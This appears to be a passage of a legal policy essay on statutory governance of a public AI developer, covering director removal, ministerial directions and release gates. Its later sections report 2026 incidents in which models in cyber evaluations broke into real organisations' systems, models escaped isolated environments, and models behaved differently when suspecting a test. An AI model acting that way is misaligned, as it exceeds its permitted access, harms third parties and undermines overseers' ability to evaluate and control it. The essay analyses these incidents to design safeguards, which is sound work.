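Neither decision answers this directly. The best argument for a protected board is that a corporation that only builds and sells models does none of the three things that made the FTC an executive body. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some bodies created by Congress hold no executive power, and mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts of America. Thomas's account of the early banks also supports the argument, because an AI developer that only managed its own data centres and products would resemble them in that respect.

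But Georgetown and the Boy Scouts are private bodies, whereas the example corporation would depend on a government grant, and the government would appoint all its directors. In 2015 the justices treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government even though Congress had stated in Amtrak's statute that it was not a federal agency. The 1940 ruling on TVA also counts against a protected board. So does a passage in *Slaughter*, quoted from an earlier case, that describes interpreting a law to carry out Congress's instructions as the essence of executive work. A board that decided what "the benefit of the public" required would be doing similar work. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

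Courts would probably strike down for-cause removal protection for the directors of an American AI corporation if the president appointed them all. They would almost certainly do so if the corporation could also license or punish other developers. The Federal Reserve exception offers little help because AI development is not monetary policy and has no comparable history.

Congress would have a better chance of protecting the board from the president if people outside government chose most of the directors, as at the Second Bank. But the public would then be funding a corporation it did not control. If Congress wanted a fully public board, it could still require five votes for major decisions, let the board choose its own chief executive, and make the president publish reasons for every dismissal. These rules would slow a president down and make interference easier to see, but he could still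 replace the board.

### A removal clause for other countries

In countries where the legislature can protect directors, the wording should cover the gaps that these disputes exposed. The example corporation's Act could provide that:

1. The minister may remove a director only for serious misconduct, persistent neglect of duty, incapacity, or a financial interest that the director concealed. Misconduct before appointment counts only if it shows that the director is unfit for the post.
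2. Disagreement with a director's vote or opinion is never a ground for removal.
3. The minister must give the director written charges and the evidence, and allow 28 days for a reply.
4. The director stays in office until a court has confirmed that the ground exists.
5. Nobody may remove a director in any other way, whether under another law or under the government's general powers.

The fifth rule responds to the TVA Act, which listed two ways to remove a director without ruling out others. The fourth could be dangerous at an AI developer if a director were accused of passing model weights to a foreign government. In such cases, a judge should be able to suspend the director's access to the corporation's computers and confidential papers within hours. The director would keep the seat, so the minister could not use an accusation to appoint a replacement before the court had ruled.

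## Setting rules for ministerial directions and informal pressure

The usual way to settle a disagreement between the board and the government is a ministerial direction, a formal instruction from the responsible minister that the corporation must obey. A well-designed Act lists the subjects on which the minister may give directions. On every other subject, the board decides and the minister's wishes have no legal force. To give a direction, the minister must first hear the board, then put the direction and the reasons in writing, publish them and report to the legislature.

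### Why give the minister any power

A formal power to issue directions can protect the corporation better than a ban on them, because it lets the board argue its case and lets voters see who made the decision. An elected government will sometimes be determined to get its way, and if the Act gives it no lawful means, it will look for others. The Act behind the Corporation for Public Broadcasting authorised no federal control, so its opponents used dismissals and funding to put pressure on it.

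A formal power of direction also makes it easier for the chair to refuse informal requests. A chair who gets an awkward phone call can reply that the minister is free to issue a direction. Without that option, the chair has to refuse outright the person who decides on reappointments.

The main objection is that ministers will keep pressuring boards privately, because doing so usually avoids the criticism that a published order attracts. The power to issue orders may even make private pressure more effective, since a board that expects to be publicly overruled has less reason to resist.

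### Britain's nationalised industries

British experience supports the objection. The Acts that nationalised coal, rail and electricity in the 1940s let ministers give the boards general directions in the national interest, but ministers rarely did so. In 1968 the House of Commons Select Committee on Nationalised Industries found that ministers had done almost the reverse of what Parliament intended, giving the industries little broad guidance and involving themselves closely in management. The economist C. D. Foster, who had worked at the Ministry of Transport, also criticised ministers for relying on private pressure.

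Ministers approved the boards' investment plans as well as choosing their members, so a chairman had good reasons to agree quietly.

A rough calculation shows why ministers preferred private pressure to published directions. Suppose a favour from the board is worth 10 points to a minister, who would lose 6 points to bad headlines by publishing a direction and 20 by being caught applying private pressure. Private pressure is then the better choice for the minister if the chance of being caught is low enough.

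- Formal direction: 10 − 6 = 4
- Private pressure that works 80 per cent of the time and comes to light 10 per cent of the time: (0.8 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 6

In this example, the minister would phone the corporation privately rather than issue a formal direction. Suppose the Act makes the corporation publish every request from an office-holder about a particular model, and protects staff who refuse unwritten requests. If private pressure then works only 40 per cent of the time, for a gain of 10 points, and comes to light 30 per cent of the time, for a loss of 20, its value to the minister falls to 4 − 6 = −2, and the formal direction becomes the better choice. If the minister would lose 15 points from the embarrassment of publishing the request, the minister would do better to drop it.

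The numbers are invented, but they show why a formal power of direction needs rules on informal contact. Those rules will miss some pressure, because a minister can send a message through a party colleague, and an ambitious director may guess what the minister wants without being told.

### India's Life Insurance Corporation

The central government may give the Life Insurance Corporation of India, a statutory corporation, written directions "in matters of policy involving public interest" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 21 in The Life Insurance Corporation Act, 1956*, 1956). If anyone disputes whether a direction concerns policy, the government's own decision is final.

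In 1957, the Corporation spent almost 12.7 million rupees, without a written direction, on shares in companies owned by Haridas Mundhra, a Calcutta businessman. Live History India's *LIC-Mundhra Scam* describes how Feroze Gandhi, an MP and the son-in-law of Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, exposed the purchase in Parliament. Gandhi said he had confidential letters between the finance minister, T. T. Krishnamachari, and the ministry's principal secretary, H. M. Patel. Nehru then asked the judge M. C. Chagla to investigate.

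Chagla held public hearings and reported in 24 days, according to The Logical Indian's *Independent India's First Big Financial Scam*. The finance ministry claimed that the purchase was meant to support the stock market. Stockbrokers on the Corporation's own investment committee testified that this could not have been the reason. They said they would have warned of an earlier episode involving Mundhra and forged shares if anyone had consulted them. Chagla concluded that the purchase was meant to help Mundhra out of his financial difficulties. He advised that a government wanting to interfere with an autonomous corporation should accept the responsibility of giving directions in writing. Krishnamachari resigned in February 1958.

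Even a fast, public inquiry could not fully reconstruct what had happened. Nehru accepted the findings on the purchase in the Lok Sabha (1958), the lower house of Parliament, but admitted that he could not explain several facts. One member later pointed out in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1959), that none of the three official inquiries had suggested corruption or bad faith by any individual. Another member argued in the Lok Sabha (1959) that any industrialist who gave enough to the ruling party could get favours from the government.

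Section 21 required directions to be in writing but did not require the Corporation to ignore unwritten ones. It also did not require the government to publish directions. A minister could therefore have ordered the same purchase in a secret letter and classed it as policy, though the letter would at least have shown who was responsible.

### Canada and the Coyne affair

Canada's central bank had the opposite problem, because its Act gave the government no formal way to overrule it on interest rates. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008) describes how this suited ministers at first. The bank's governor, James Coyne, kept interest rates high in the late 1950s and criticised the government's economic policies in speeches. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, said the government had no power over the bank and was not responsible for its actions, although he had argued the reverse in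 opposition five years earlier.

Ministers lost patience and tried to remove Coyne, attacking him over a pension that the bank's directors had raised from $12,000 to $25,000. Coyne asked two directors whom they would appoint in his place. According to Coyne, the answer was "We haven't been told that yet", although the law gave the choice to the directors, subject to the government's approval.

In June 1961 the government introduced a one-sentence bill declaring the governor's office vacant. The House of Commons passed it quickly, but the opposition Liberals controlled the Senate, which heard Coyne's defence and rejected the bill. Coyne (1961) called this a vindication and resigned on 13 July. The government may have been partly right about interest rates. Siklos found monetary policy too tight for about two quarters, but judged the overall case against Coyne "not proven".

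Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, set out his terms before taking the job (Rasminsky, 1961). The bank should run monetary policy in ordinary times and resist day-to-day pressure from any source. If a serious conflict persisted, the government could formally instruct the bank and would then be responsible for the policy. A governor who could not carry it out in good conscience should resign.

Parliament adopted most of this in 1967, though not the duty to resign. Under the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister must consult the governor and get cabinet approval before issuing a directive. The directive must be in writing, in specific terms and for a stated period. The government must publish it at once and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament next sits.

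Chant (2022), in *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence*, calls the directive a "safety valve" and reports that no government had used it, although a former governor suggested that one had considered it at least once. Publicity may have deterred ministers, or they may have got enough of what they wanted in private; the record doesn't show which. Still, under the law, ministers could no longer blame the bank for a policy while claiming, as Fleming had, that they had no power to change it.

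### Australia's failed repeal

Australia has a more detailed procedure under section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The treasurer and the relevant board of the central bank must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, may then decide the policy by order. The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility, and must give Parliament the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement.

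| | India's insurance corporation | Bank of Canada | Reserve Bank of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Central government | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Governor-General, on ministers' advice |
| How the corporation is heard | The section has no rule | The minister consults the governor | The board writes a statement |
| What the government must publish | The section has no rule | The directive | The order and both sides' statements |
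| Deadline for telling parliament | None in the section | 15 days if sitting; otherwise within 15 sitting days | 15 sitting days |

An independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the government's power to intervene in monetary policy. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction*, the reviewers thought the power put the independence of monetary policy at risk, and argued that countries whose governments had intervened had suffered higher inflation. The government included the repeal in a 2023 bill.

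The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* collects evidence given to a Senate committee, and it contains one of the best debates on this kind of power. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, pointed out that no government had ever used it. He thought direct confrontation between ministers and the bank was unhealthy, and that Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law. He also said similar countries had no such power, though Canada has one.

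Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, replied that Parliament would pass hasty legislation in a crisis, whereas section 11 already set out a procedure. The economist Richard Denniss argued that repeal might reduce the bank's independence, because senior ministers would put pressure on board members privately. The economist Steven Hamilton cited the 1930s, when the chair of the central bank refused to lend to a government that wanted to spend more, and the government had no recourse.

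The bill stalled after the opposition withdrew its support, fearing that the government would fill the new boards with allies. InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation* reported that the Greens then supported the bill in return for keeping the section 11 override and another power. The Greens had earlier demanded an immediate cut in interest rates. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* noted that Labor, the governing party, kept the override but refused to use it to force a cut. A real disadvantage of a formal power is that other politicians can press the minister to use it.

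Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* left the section 11 override intact. It also gave board members "complete discretion" and freedom from direction by anyone, including the government, but only "subject to this Act", so the override still prevails. Such an override can coexist with formal independence. The *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* notes that an earlier government formally recognised the bank's independence in 1996, when section 11 was already in force.

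Australia's requirement to publish both sides' statements would suit an AI developer, but its deadline of 15 sitting days would be too long. If a parliament sat four days a week in alternate weeks, 15 sitting days would take about seven weeks. By then the corporation could have published a model's weights, and nobody could recall them.

### What the US government asked of Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, objected to limits that Anthropic, a private company, had set on the use of its model Claude. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified government work but, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

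In February the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) lists two legal bases, one in defence law and one in federal rules on information technology security. Anthropic challenged the designation in court on 9 March.

The government has a serious case, because it is elected and responsible for national defence, and voters did not choose Anthropic to decide which lawful military operations may use AI. But laws written before AI may not limit its use enough. For example, a rule that lets police read public posts did much less harm when reading millions of them required thousands of officers.

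With a statutory corporation, the legislature can set the limits itself, which answers the complaint about a private veto, but it has to write them into the Act. If the minister had a general power of direction, a one-page order could remove both limits that Anthropic defended.

The Cairo Review reports that, at the time of the June 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5, the government believed someone had found a way round the model's safeguards but, by Anthropic's account, gave no evidence or details. Officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies seem to have improvised the decision between them. A rule requiring one minister to sign written reasons would have made clear who was responsible, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret.

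### Release dates, political answers and access

A minister may want the example corporation to release a model early, perhaps before an election or a rival's launch. The Act should forbid any direction to release a model or shorten its testing, because the harm from an early release may be impossible to undo. A direction to delay is safer, and the government may know of a threat that the board does not. But a minister could hold back a model because its answers embarrassed the government. Limiting the delay to 90 days would help, as would making the government compensate the corporation for lost income if the model had already met the Act's safety conditions. In the earlier testing example, a three-month delay cost 50 million, and the ministry would have to show that sum in its accounts.

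No minister should be able to direct a model's answers to the public about parties, elections, office-holders or government policy. If the corporation's models answer 20 million questions a day and one in 200 concerns government policy, a small change to the models' instructions could alter 100,000 answers a day, and each user would see only their own. Even a direction to be "balanced" could do harm if it led to answers that presented a rise in the official unemployment rate as a matter of opinion.

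Ministers will sometimes find real errors in the models' answers. They could report these through the same public form as everyone else, and the corporation would publish the complaint and any change it made. In an emergency, ministers could direct the corporation to have its models pass on practical information such as evacuation routes.

Police and military access raises three separate issues. An agency that wants to use a model can sign a contract within the limits in the Act. If it wants someone's conversations with a model, it should need a court order naming that person. If it wants a copy of the weights, the corporation should refuse and offer to run the model on the agency's secure network instead. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights can use the model without depending on the developer's policy. A single transfer could therefore make all the other limits useless.

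### Secret instructions

Some directions cannot be public at first. If a hostile state had found a way to make a model reveal military plans, announcing why the model was being withdrawn could help the attacker. But any minister who wanted to avoid criticism would also have an obvious reason to use a power to give secret directions.

The Act could require a judge to approve keeping a ministerial direction secret, for no more than six months at a time. A legislative committee chaired by an opposition member would receive the full text immediately, and the corporation would publish the number of secret directions in force. Judges may defer too readily to national security claims, so the Act should also forbid secret changes to any model the public uses. The corporation could still withdraw such a model without telling users why.

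### Could a government use its developer to stay in power?

The R Street Institute warns that government ownership of AI endangers competition, free speech and freedom more generally. The worst case is a government using its own AI developer to stay in power. Rulers who want to spy on opponents or suppress protests have always needed many people to help them, and some of those people refuse. AI systems could do some of that work instead. A government could also have a model subtly favour the ruling party, or report on activists who use it.

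One reply is that governments can pressure private developers too. Anthropic lost government contracts after defending its two limits, and another company might have given in without telling anyone. The Cairo Review reports that AI executives believe the government expects early access to their new models, although the June executive order made such access voluntary. The Review also predicts that leading developers will stay in private hands but increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure. A private company can also drop its own limits overnight, whereas a statutory corporation would need the legislature to change the Act.

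That reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic could refuse in public and go to court while continuing to sell to other customers. The example corporation gets 85 per cent of its income from the government, so its directors would find a long fight much harder. A public developer is probably easier for its own government to misuse than a private one with many customers. The danger would be greatest if the corporation were the only supplier of AI to the police, the army and the public, so the government should avoid giving it a monopoly.

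No clause can stop a government that is willing to ignore the courts, but a clear prohibition would still help an engineer who received an improper order, because the engineer would be obeying the law by refusing.

### A model direction clause

The example corporation's Act could provide that:

1. The minister may direct the corporation only to delay or withdraw a model for up to 90 days, to provide services or practical information in a declared emergency, or to supply the police or armed forces for up to a year.
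2. No direction may require the corporation to release a model, shorten its testing, influence what it tells the public about politics, hand over its weights, or disclose a user's conversations without a court order.
3. The corporation must not supply AI for mass surveillance of the population, or for weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. No direction may override this rule.
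4. The minister must give the board a signed draft with reasons and an end date, and allow 14 days for a written reply, or 24 hours in an emergency.
5. A direction takes effect only when the minister has published it with the reasons and the board's reply. The minister must lay all three before the legislature within three sitting days.
6. A judge may allow a direction to stay secret for up to six months at a time if publishing it would endanger national security. An opposition-chaired committee must receive it immediately, and it may not alter a model that the public uses.
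7. Any other request from a minister, adviser or official has no legal force. The corporation must publish every such request about a particular model within 30 days, except for details that a judge has allowed it to withhold. Nobody may punish a member of staff for refusing or reporting one.

Clause 7 would also cover reasonable requests, such as a health official asking when a hospital model will be ready. Publishing these requests would be a minor nuisance and would stop some officials from asking useful questions. The clause could exempt ordinary technical discussions under a signed contract if they concerned only the version the customer was buying.

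## Writing safety duties into the Act

Limits on ministerial directions stop a minister from forcing the corporation to release a model early, but its board might still release one early to earn money or beat a rival. The example corporation's mandate forbids it to release a model that fails "the safety conditions in this Act", so the drafters must write those conditions and decide who can go to court when the corporation breaks them.

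### Six kinds of clause

A safety duty is a legal obligation on the corporation to prevent or limit harm from its AI systems. The table lists six kinds of clause, from weakest to strongest, and gives the usual legal position on each in common-law countries such as Britain and New Zealand. An Act can change most of these positions, for example by letting anyone sue.

| Clause and sample wording | What a court can do | Who can go to court | How far judges defer to the corporation | A release that breaches it |
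|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause: "The purpose of the corporation is to develop safe AI" | Interpret the rest of the Act in its light | People affected by a decision, though they rarely win | Almost completely | Stands, unless it serves no purpose in the Act |
| Duty to have regard: "must have regard to the risk of harm" | Declare the decision unlawful or cancel it | People with a real interest in the decision | A lot on the decision, little on whether the board looked into the risk | The board may be able to make the same decision again, after proper inquiry |
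| Duty to aim at a result: "must seek to prevent serious harm" | Intervene if the board made no real effort | People with a real interest | A lot | Usually stands |
| Duty to take reasonable steps: "must take all reasonable steps to prevent serious harm" | Impose a fine, or award damages if the Act allows | A regulator, and injured people if the Act allows | Less, because judges hear other experts | Usually stands, but the corporation pays |
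| Release gate: "has no power to release a model without a certificate" | Stop the release | Whoever the Act names | Hardly at all on whether a certificate exists | Is outside the corporation's powers |
| Prohibition: "must not supply AI for mass surveillance" | Order the corporation to stop | Whoever the Act names | Hardly at all | Is unlawful, and no certificate can cure it |

A purpose clause rarely decides a case, but it can lead courts to read other clauses more strictly. New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 aims to give workers the highest level of protection that is reasonably practicable. In *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, the High Court judge Gault (2026) cited this purpose as a reason to hold company officers to a high standard.

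### The duty to consider a risk

Police in South Wales used software about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, who had been near two of these operations, sued. British public bodies have a duty to consider whether their policies could discriminate. According to the Court of Appeal's *R Bridges v CC South Wales ors Press Summary* (2020), the police breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

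The police lost because they had not asked whether the software was biased, although the judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. The Law Gazette reported that the breach began before the police used the software and was still continuing. However, the court's only remedy was a declaration that the police had broken the law.

A duty like this would catch an AI developer that never tested its model for a known danger, but it would do much less about a board that read an alarming test report, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway.

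### Aiming at a result and guaranteeing one

A duty to "seek to prevent" harm allows for some failure, because judges usually accept that a public body with limited money will sometimes miss its aims. Deleting "seek to" makes the duty much stricter. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), itself a statutory corporation, was under a duty of this stricter kind at its Dounreay site in Scotland. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required it to ensure that its nuclear material did not injure people or damage their property. In *UKAEA Sets the Record Straight on Particles Work*, the authority acknowledged that its liability was "sole and strict", meaning that a victim need not prove carelessness.

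Geoffrey Minter, who owned a nearby beach, sued in 2002 after radioactive particles turned up there and five years of campaigning had failed (O'Hare, 2002, *Beach owner sues over radioactive waste*). The judge, Lady Paton, found that UKAEA had failed in its duty but held that the law did not let her order the detailed clean-up he wanted. Compensation was easier to obtain: in an English case under the same Act, a judge found the Ministry of Defence in breach after contamination led a buyer to abandon the purchase of an estate, according to Estates Gazette.

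Strict liability would be a suitable way to make an AI developer compensate victims, but it would be harder to use than it is against a nuclear operator. Investigators can trace a radioactive particle to a reactor, but the victim of a fraud may never learn which model wrote the message.

Punishment can also come very late. UKAEA pleaded guilty to four charges after an investigation by Scotland's environmental regulator (World Nuclear News' *Dounreay mistakes admitted*). The court fined it £140,000 for breaches between 1963 and 1984, more than 20 years after the last one (World Nuclear News' *Dounreay fine*). Even a prompt fine is a weak threat to a publicly funded body. If a court fined the example corporation 10 million, the finance ministry could add that amount to its next grant.

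### Reasonable steps

A duty to take reasonable steps concerns the corporation's conduct, so a court can find a breach even if nobody has been hurt. One of the best-known tests of what is reasonable comes from a case that a miner's widow brought against Britain's National Coal Board, another statutory corporation. The law required mine owners to keep the roofs of underground roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that this meant showing a "gross disproportion" between a small risk and the sacrifice needed to avoid it.

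The *Edwards* test is stricter than an even comparison of costs and benefits. In the earlier testing example, a delay that cost 50 million and avoided 45 million of expected harm failed an even comparison, but under *Edwards* the corporation would still have to wait. The corporation would not have to spend another 200 million to avoid 5 million of harm, because that cost is 40 times the benefit.

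The New Zealand case shows that individuals can be convicted for breaching such a duty. In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a worker at the Port of Auckland. The port barred anyone from coming within three container widths, about seven metres, of a working crane, but a supervisor had let Kalati and a colleague work closer. Night-shift workers often took shortcuts. The port pleaded guilty to safety offences, and a court convicted its chief executive, Tony Gibson, of failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the port had a proper exclusion zone and that people followed it. The court fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs.

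Gibson appealed and lost. Gault accepted that he was a dedicated manager who had introduced many safety improvements, and defence witnesses thought he was doing at least as much as his peers. But Gault held that "reasonable" does not necessarily mean the average of what others would do. On that reasoning, an AI developer could not defend weak testing just by showing that private laboratories tested no better.

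The port's own statute made its principal objective to operate "as a successful business", the same words New Zealand uses for its state enterprises. The safety duty came from a separate law and applied regardless, so the port is a real example of a commercial objective under a fixed constraint. The safety law also excluded ministers from the officers it could punish, so a minister who pressed a port to work faster would not have faced the same charge.

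### The dam and the snail darter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) faced both a precondition and a prohibition in building the Tellico Dam, which it began in 1967. Local citizens and conservation groups sued, and a court barred TVA from completing the dam until it had filed a proper study of the environmental effects. The order lasted until late 1973, when the court accepted TVA's final study, according to Justia's copy of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TVA v. Hill* (1978).

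The court could enforce this gate easily because it only had to decide whether TVA had produced an adequate study. But the study did not have to show that the dam was harmless, so TVA could then resume construction. A release gate for AI models has the same weakness if it requires only a safety report.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 was much tougher. It required federal bodies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. A biologist had just discovered a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood, and opponents sued again. By then the dam was about 80 per cent complete, and TVA stood to lose $53 million of the $78 million already spent. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably endanger the fish's survival but refused to stop it.

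The Supreme Court ruled six to three that TVA could not complete the Tellico Dam. The majority concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost" and had not changed the law merely by voting more money for the dam. Congress exempted the dam the following year.

A prohibition leaves a court no room to weigh trade-offs, so it suits only things the legislature never wants the corporation to do. The example corporation's Act already has two prohibitions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most models will be useful as well as risky, and a gate suits them better because the corporation can release them once it has shown they are safe enough.

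A statutory corporation may do only what its Act permits, so under the table's wording, "has no power to release", a contract to supply an uncertified model might be void. That would give customers a strong reason to check the certificate. But voiding the contract would also hurt a hospital that had bought the model in good faith, so the Act should guarantee refunds and let essential services continue while the hospital finds a replacement. Since nobody can recall published weights, the gate has to give people time to go to court before a release.

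### Thresholds that go out of date

A gate needs a test for which models it covers. The simplest test for a court to apply is a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how quickly it became clear that this threshold could miss capable models. In the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced models that got better results partly by using more computing power to answer each question. One of them, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but was better at coding than many leading models.

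Measuring the calculations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed run. A developer trying to avoid the law would leave out as much as it could.

The training run in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performed 500 trillion useful calculations a second, the run would total about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is less than half the Californian threshold, so the example corporation could train its largest model without triggering duties that apply only above that threshold.

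Vague wording, such as "must not create an unreasonable risk", lasts longer. But the corporation could dispute its meaning, and a court might not settle it until after the harm has happened. Vagueness can also be unlawful. In the facial recognition case, the police lost on privacy grounds too, because the rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the software and whom to put on the watchlist.

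Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the developer instead of the model, for example by covering companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. An enabling Act needs no such test because it applies to a single named developer. Its gate can cover every model the corporation makes, with a quicker check for small ones, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage.

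The standards that a model must meet to pass the gate will also need updating, and there are three main ways to do it:

- **A separate body writes the standards.** It can act quickly and employ experts. An early version of a later Californian bill used a similar device, letting the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to the California State Assembly. But a body that can change only a number may be stuck with the wrong measure, so it should be able to replace the measure as well.
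- **The Act sets dates for review.** This stops everyone from forgetting about the standards. California makes large developers review their own safety frameworks every year, Brookings notes, but a test for AI models can go out of date sooner than that.
- **Regulations can tighten the standards, but only a new statute can loosen them.** This prevents a government from quietly weakening them. It also makes mistakes hard to fix, and a minister could "tighten" a standard to block a model that gave embarrassing answers.

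Safety duties would work best if the Act set the level of protection and a separate body wrote the tests. The Act could list the harms to be prevented, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. The body would review the tests every six months and would not take instructions from the minister. It could tighten a test immediately, or replace a faulty one if it published its reasons for thinking that the new test protected the public at least as well. Only the legislature could lower the level of protection. If the body missed a review, the existing tests would stay in force.

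The example corporation's standards should also be public, because otherwise outsiders could not tell whether a model had met them or whether the government had made an exception. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a campaign group criticised the US government in August 2026 for planning to share its AI framework only with a small set of companies.

### Harm before release

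A gate that applied only at release would come too late for some risks. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems inside their own companies first. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover this internal use too. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said developers had often not put internal safeguards in place.

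In 2026 models caused harm while developers were still testing them. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that testers asked the company's models to break into simulated computer networks and told them that they had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. They were running without the usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

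At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had ignored or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their task. Its pre-release checks had not shown that the problem was this serious. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

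The changes to Anthropic's account are a good reason to require updated incident reports and an outside investigation. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff. A public corporation's Act could entitle an investigator to that access without the developer's consent.

Public ownership would not have prevented these failures. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

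### A release gate for the example corporation

If the law sets no conditions for releasing a model, a government may try to control releases through informal requests. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its model Mythos. Officials seemed to worry about misuse, and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well as other customers. Published legal conditions for release would separate safety concerns from the government's wish, as a customer, to be served first.

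The example corporation's Act could provide that:

1. The corporation has no power to test a model for dangerous abilities, use it in its own work, offer it to outsiders or publish its weights without a certificate for that step. One standing certificate may cover all models that cost less than 5 million to develop, except any that prove more dangerous than expected.
2. To get a testing certificate, the corporation must show that the model cannot reach outside systems, or that any access is necessary and tightly limited. Someone able to stop the test must monitor it throughout.
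3. For any other certificate, the corporation must provide all its test results, including bad ones, an estimate of the harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and a plan for monitoring the model. It must also report whether the model behaved differently when it seemed to suspect a test.
4. An assessor whom an outside regulator chooses and pays must decide whether the model meets the published standards. The corporation has the burden of proof.
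5. The corporation must publish the certificate, the assessor's reasons and a summary of the evidence at least 14 days before offering a model to outsiders or publishing its weights. It may leave out details that would help someone cause harm.
6. A certificate lapses if the corporation retrains the model or gives it significant new tools. The corporation must report a serious incident to the assessor within 24 hours, and the assessor may suspend the certificate.
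7. In a declared emergency, six directors may let named public bodies use an uncertified model for up to 14 days. The model must stay on computers that the corporation controls.
8. Each director who votes for a release must take reasonable steps to check the evidence and sign a statement describing them. It is an offence for a director to fail to do so, or for anyone, including a minister, to press a director to breach this section.
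9. Anyone may ask a court to stop a step that lacks a valid certificate, and the court must stop it.

The corporation could model its reports on internal AI use on an existing standard. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers one that covers the internal-use reports required by three existing regulatory frameworks.

The notice period in clause 5 would give opponents time to go to court. At the earlier rate of 50 million for a three-month delay, a 14-day delay would cost the corporation about 8 million in lost income for each major model. That seems a reasonable price, because the corporation cannot fully recall a model once it is released.

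Clause 4 could give the government a new way to interfere. A ministry that underfunded the regulator could leave the assessor with too few staff to certify anything. The Act could set a 60-day deadline and let the corporation ask a court to order a decision if the assessor misses it. It should not treat a missed deadline as approval, because the same staff shortage would then let dangerous models through.

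The emergency exception might let a public health agency use a promising model during an epidemic. Even if a minister declared the emergency, the directors would decide whether the agency could use the model.

Personal responsibility could deter good candidates from joining the board, and some directors might vote against every release to protect themselves. The New Zealand approach reduces both problems, because a director who takes reasonable steps commits no offence even if the model later causes harm. An independent prosecutor should bring any charges, since a minister who controlled prosecutions could use them to remove directors.

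### Hard cases

The gate might well have prevented the Anthropic incidents. To get a testing certificate, the corporation would have had to check every route to the internet before the test, and someone monitoring the test live could have stopped the model. The gate would have been less reliable against the OpenAI failure because, by Anthropic's account, models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which an assessor could not have checked for. Live monitoring might still have limited the damage.

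A model that detects a test is harder to deal with because it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose the corporation runs 1,000 tests and the model does something dangerous in two of them, a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. In 900 of the tests, the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, and both failures occur in the other 100. The failure rate in those 100 tests is 2 per cent, and with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent.

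Clause 3 would make the corporation report both figures, but a model might suspect a test without mentioning it. A model can also mistake real systems for part of an exercise, as happened in Anthropic's incidents, and that is dangerous too. The assessor should therefore give a lot of weight to what a model could do if it behaved badly, and not rely mainly on its behaviour in tests. For a model with very dangerous abilities, the assessor could forbid the corporation to publish the weights and at first limit online access to a small group of users.

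In the third case, a rival is about to release a similar model. The corporation's managers would argue that the danger will exist anyway, so waiting only loses money. Suppose the corporation's model would cause 100 million of expected harm if released alone, but only 30 million of extra harm if the rival's model were already out. Another month of testing would cost 50 million and remove the harm from the corporation's model.

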